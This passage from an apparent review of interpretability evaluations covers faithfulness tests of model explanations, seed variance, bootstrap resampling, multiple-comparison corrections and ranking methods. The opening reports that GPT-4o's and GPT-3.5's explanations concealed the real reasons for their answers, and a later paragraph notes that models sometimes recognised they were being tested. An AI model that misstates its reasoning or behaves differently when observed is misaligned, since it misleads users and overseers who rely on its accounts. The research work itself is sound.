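GPT-4o almost always answered that the question couldn't be settled, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the rewritten question left out the men's wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues think safety training made the model cautious about social groups, a reason that never appeared in its explanations.

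On 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30. GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, scored highest both times, but the 90 per cent intervals overlap widely. On the bias questions, for example, its interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 and GPT-4o's from 0.24 to 0.86. The companies haven't published the models' sizes, and the models also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate an effect of size.

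The measure may also put models whose answers change less at a disadvantage. No concept had much effect on Claude's answers to the bake sale question, so there was almost nothing for its explanations to get right or wrong, yet Claude still scored 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. If more capable models change their answers less often, more of their scores will be as uninformative as this one. A higher score also isn't always safer. GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed social bias, which Matton and colleagues consider possibly more harmful than concealing caution.

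*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that changing one concept at a time misses reasons that depend on combinations, and reports that the method produced medically inconsistent patients on breast cancer records. Using real patients avoids both problems but makes it harder to tell which feature an explanation concealed. Earlier evidence on model size also conflicts. The same paper cites Siegel and colleagues (2025) for a positive trend and Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) for a mixed one.

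### How old the tested models are

None of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026, so the models they tested are all about a year or more older than the newest ones available in December 2026.

| Comparison | Newest model tested | Released | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marjanović and colleagues | OPT-350M | May 2022 | 4½ years |
| Matton and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2½ years |
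| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3 | April 2025 | Over 1½ years |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 1 year |

The prediction test would be the easiest to update, since it uses public datasets and needs only API access. But models occasionally showed signs of recognising that they were being tested. If newer models recognise the test more often, their explanations in it may be a poor guide to the ones they give users.

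## How a comparison is checked

Repeating these comparisons on newer models will produce a new ranking of methods, and that ranking will be partly due to chance. A different random seed, sample of texts or way of averaging might have put another method first. Researchers can check for most of these effects with ordinary statistics, though some of the checks multiply the computation required.

### One training run or several

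Loncour and colleagues explain that the random seed used in fine-tuning determines the order of the training texts, which units dropout switches off, and the starting weights of the layer that produces the label. Marjanović and colleagues list one seed and one set of settings per model for the tweets and hate-speech posts in the 2024 study. For the film reviews, they took the settings from earlier papers and public model pages, and list no seed. A difference between BERT and GPT-2 in their results could therefore come from chance variation between training runs rather than from the models.

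For the tweets and posts, the researchers searched for the best learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. They listed the seeds 37, 24, 2 and 6 for the three smaller models and 42 for the other two, so the search may have picked some of the seeds too. If so, the published accuracies come partly from lucky runs, and new runs would probably score a little lower.

For *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random seed. On film reviews, two runs gave the same label 98 per cent of the time. On RTE, a small dataset where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, two runs agreed only 72 per cent of the time in one version of the task. Accuracy there averaged 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 18 points, probably because some runs never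 learned the task. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2022 review of 85 papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

The labels on film reviews in the 2024 study were therefore probably stable, but the explanations may not have been. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) reports that similarly accurate copies of a French news classifier gave different explanations for the same prediction. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that retraining had only a limited effect, but this result comes from a single retraining, which is not enough to measure how much runs vary.

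Repeated fine-tuning would show whether the 2024 ranking holds for the models in general or only for particular runs. Researchers could fine-tune BERT and GPT-2 five times each and measure how much more robust Integrated Gradients is than SmoothGrad after each run. The table shows two possible outcomes that share the same first run.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
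| Outcome 1, BERT | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Outcome 1, GPT-2 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Outcome 2, BERT | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Outcome 2, GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

A researcher who had only the first run would conclude in both cases that the best method depends on the model. With all five runs, the 95 per cent interval for BERT's average lead is about ±0.02 in the first case and ±0.09 in the second. In the second case, the apparent difference between the models was variation between runs.

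Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, and Zhou and colleagues concede that five seeds may be too few for general conclusions. All the copies of BERT also start from the same pre-trained network, so repeated fine-tuning can't show how much the results would change if someone pre-trained BERT again.

### Resampling whole texts

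The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which texts are in the test set. From a set of 62 reviews, a computer draws 62 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval. Basu and Chakraborty use 200 resamples, so only about five results lie beyond each end of the interval. Using 10,000 would take little extra computation, because no model has to run again.

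When a test includes several versions of each text, resampling must draw whole texts and keep all their versions together. Suppose one explanation method beats another on 38 of the 62 reviews, and ten noisy versions of each review all give the same verdict. Resampling whole reviews gives a win rate of 61 per cent with an interval from about 49 to 73, which includes a tie. Resampling the 620 versions separately narrows the interval to about 57 to 65 and makes the lead look clear, even though the extra versions add no information about how the methods would do on other reviews.

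Versions usually agree less perfectly than that. With $m$ versions per text and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of versions of the same text, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent texts by a factor of

$$1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Miller (2024) measured the effect on real benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and grouping each problem's translations made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28. At that value, the 10,478 clean and noisy film reviews available for each model in the 2024 study would be equivalent to about 220 independent ones. On DROP, grouping the 9,622 questions by their 588 passages made the standard error three times as large.

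Grouping doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research ideas from four language models. Grouping widened the intervals by 11 to 27 per cent, but the models' ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

Miller also recommends comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question, and the same applies to explanation methods. Two methods usually score lower on the same texts, and taking differences removes that shared variation. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if each method were tested on a separate set of texts.

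Neither the bootstrap nor a formula can make a very small test reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formula for error bars fails with fewer than a few hundred items, including when the items come in groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups. When the groups are 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5 per cent false alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. The 62 film reviews barely meet the 50-group minimum, and the five models in the 2024 study are far too few to support statistical claims about language models in general.

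*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) correctly keeps all versions of a task together when resampling, but one analysis has only 29 tasks. For its results by dataset, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* resamples five predictor models, which allows only 126 different combinations. Its main conclusion also held with other sets of predictors, other prompts, and questions that were more similar or less similar, which is better evidence than the intervals from resampling.

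### Counting every comparison

A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm in one out of 20 cases where there is no real difference. If a researcher makes 100 comparisons between methods that are equally good, about five will look significant. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4 per cent. Comparing 21 uncertainty scores with each other on a single task takes 210 tests, so about ten would look significant even if all the scores were equally good. The main table of correlations in the 2024 study has 240 entries, with the strongest in bold and no intervals or correction for the number of tests.

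The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a researcher reports as significant. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, choose a tolerable share $q$, and find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The first $k$ results count as significant. The table shows the six smallest p-values from ten comparisons, with $q = 0.05$. The other four are above 0.05.

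| k | p-value | Limit | Significant without correction | Significant with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | Yes | No |

Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, would accept only the first two. Either correction works only if the researcher counts every comparison, including the ones left out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore applies the correction to all pairs of models instead of letting users choose the pairs.

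The correction can also make a test too strict to find anything, as in Basu and Chakraborty's test of Integrated Gradients on short reviews. If $b$ of the $M$ random sets of words do at least as well as the explanation, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{M + 1}$$

With the 50 random sets used for larger models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02. For a single good explanation among 500 to pass on its own at the same study's $q$ of 0.10, the test would need 4,999 random sets, about 100 times as many. A researcher who wants a result for each text has to account for this when choosing the number of random sets.

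### Averages, ranks and Elo

Most comparisons end by combining results from several tasks into one ranking. Suppose two uncertainty scores, A and B, have these AUROCs:

| | Trivia | Maths | Code | Translation | Mean AUROC | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.25 |

A has the better mean because of its large lead on trivia, but B has the better mean rank because it narrowly wins the other three tasks. Neither summary shows that the better choice depends on the task. Someone who needs a score for trivia and goes by mean rank would choose B, which does much worse on that task.

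Ielanskyi and colleagues proposed Elo ratings in 2025 as another way to combine results. They treat each combination of a dataset and a model as a game, which the method with the better result wins. With ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A and the change after a game are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. Every method starts at 1,000 and $K$ is 2, so the winner of the first game gains one point. After 100,000 games between randomly chosen pairs, a gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. In the example, B wins three games out of four, so its rating would settle about 190 points above A's.

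Elo, like the mean rank, does not account for the size of each win. When every method has run on every task, the two should give nearly the same order, because a method's mean rank depends only on the share of rivals it beats. Ielanskyi and colleagues see an advantage when methods have run on different tasks, since Elo can still compare them through shared opponents. But *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) shows that Elo can give an inconsistent ranking when pairings are chosen arbitrarily, even if the pairwise results are consistent. The 100,000 games also replay the results of a few dozen experiments, so stable ratings show only that the calculation has converged, and new datasets could still give a different ranking.

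All these summaries depend on which tasks and methods the researcher includes. In one example from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), adding a near-copy of one task moves the competitor with the best average to last place among three. In another, three competitors have equal Elo ratings, but adding a duplicate of one raises one rival's rating and lowers the other's. In the table above, replacing trivia with three similar trivia datasets would give A and B three wins each and erase B's lead in mean rank. Ielanskyi and colleagues publish separate ratings for each kind of task, which at least lets readers see the reversals.

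### Retesting a ranking

A ranking may change on another dataset even when the task stays the same. Basu and Chakraborty tested four explanation methods with BERT on short and long English film reviews. The table gives the average sufficiency score, where higher is better in their version.

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 0.182 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.492 | 0.149 |
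| Attention | 0.398 | 0.385 |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0.519 |

The plain gradient rose from last to first, and LIME fell from first to third. LIME may have fallen because it has to estimate the effect of many more words in a long review.

A consistent result isn't necessarily a good one. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* compared the scores that each of four attribution methods gave to the same words in four datasets. The scores correlated strongly for every method, including one that had done badly in a test that removed its top-scoring words.

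The wording of a prompt can also reverse a ranking of explanation methods. When Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 five differently worded prompts for short reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 11 points above the gradient's to 12 points below. On sentence pairs, attention led by 49 and 72 points with two prompts and trailed by 3 with another.

Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of languages shows how a retest can separate two possible causes. With attention explanations from GPT-2, the win rate was 15.8 per cent on French film reviews and 52.4 per cent on German customer feedback from social media. The explanations may work much better in German, or the difference may come from the type of text. Basu and Chakraborty therefore had a translation model put 200 English film reviews into both languages.

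| | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original texts | 15.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-2, translated texts | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, translated texts | 36.3% | 41.4% |

On the same reviews, German went from 37 points ahead of French to 4 points behind, so most of the original gap came from something other than the language. The 4-point gap doesn't show that French is better, because with 200 texts it could easily be chance. Both translated results are well below GPT-2's 61 per cent on English reviews, so language may still matter, although awkward translations could also explain the difference.

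The original French figure of 15.8 per cent is doubtful. Another table in the paper, which tests different rationale lengths, gives 49.0 per cent for what appears to be the same combination of model, language, method and length. That is far outside the published interval of 11 to 20 around the original figure. If 49.0 is correct, there was hardly any gap between the languages to explain.

A ranking can also result from a bug in the scoring code. Ielanskyi and colleagues found one in a widely used implementation of two word-overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU. ROUGE-2 gives a score of zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and BLEU does the same below four words. The correct answer "Canberra" therefore scores zero against the reference "Canberra", and testing the code on one such answer would have revealed the bug. Most reference answers in the datasets they examined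 have only one or two words, so the bug affected a large share of the labels.

### A minimum procedure

The steps below are in the order a researcher would take them. The cheap checks on the code come before the expensive runs.

| Step | Failure it catches | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the main comparison, the measure and the way of combining results | Picking the correctness function that makes a favoured score look best | Almost none | The chosen measure may still be a bad one |
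| 2. Run the code on cases with known answers | Zero marks for "Canberra"; Guided Backpropagation that returns the plain gradient | A few hours | Finds only the faults someone thinks to test for |
| 3. Add random explanations, or answer length for uncertainty scores | High raw scores that random words would also get | About 50 times the computation with 50 random sets; almost nothing for answer length | Beating a random choice is a low bar |
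| 4. Use several judges if answers need marking | A lead that depends on one judge | About $40 for Ielanskyi and colleagues | Judges can share a mistake |
| 5. Fine-tune each model at least five times | A failed or lucky run, as on RTE | Five times the training and testing | All runs share one pre-trained network |
| 6. Compute intervals for paired differences by resampling whole texts | Treating thousands of noisy copies of 62 reviews as independent | Minutes | Unreliable below about 50 texts |
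| 7. Correct for every comparison made | About ten false alarms among 210 pairs | Seconds, and some real differences missed | Can't count tests that nobody recorded |
| 8. Publish results for each task beside any average | An overall winner that loses on most tasks | A longer table | Readers must decide which task resembles theirs |
| 9. Repeat the main comparison on a second dataset and with another prompt, and translate the texts if it involves languages | LIME's fall on long reviews; the gap between French and German | At least twice the testing | Two datasets are still a small sample |

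Random baselines and repeated training take the most computing time. Basu and Chakraborty report about 200 hours of GPU time for their whole study, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they have not tested ways to reduce the computation for models above 70 billion. Researchers who use a model as released have no fine-tuning to repeat, but they can sample its answers repeatedly instead.

Researchers can offset the extra computation of repeated training by testing fewer kinds of noise. Five training runs with three kinds of noise, two noise levels and one order of words, plus the clean texts, would need about 2 million attributions, roughly a fifth of the full 2024 grid. This would provide less detail about noise, but it could show whether the ranking of methods holds with a new seed.
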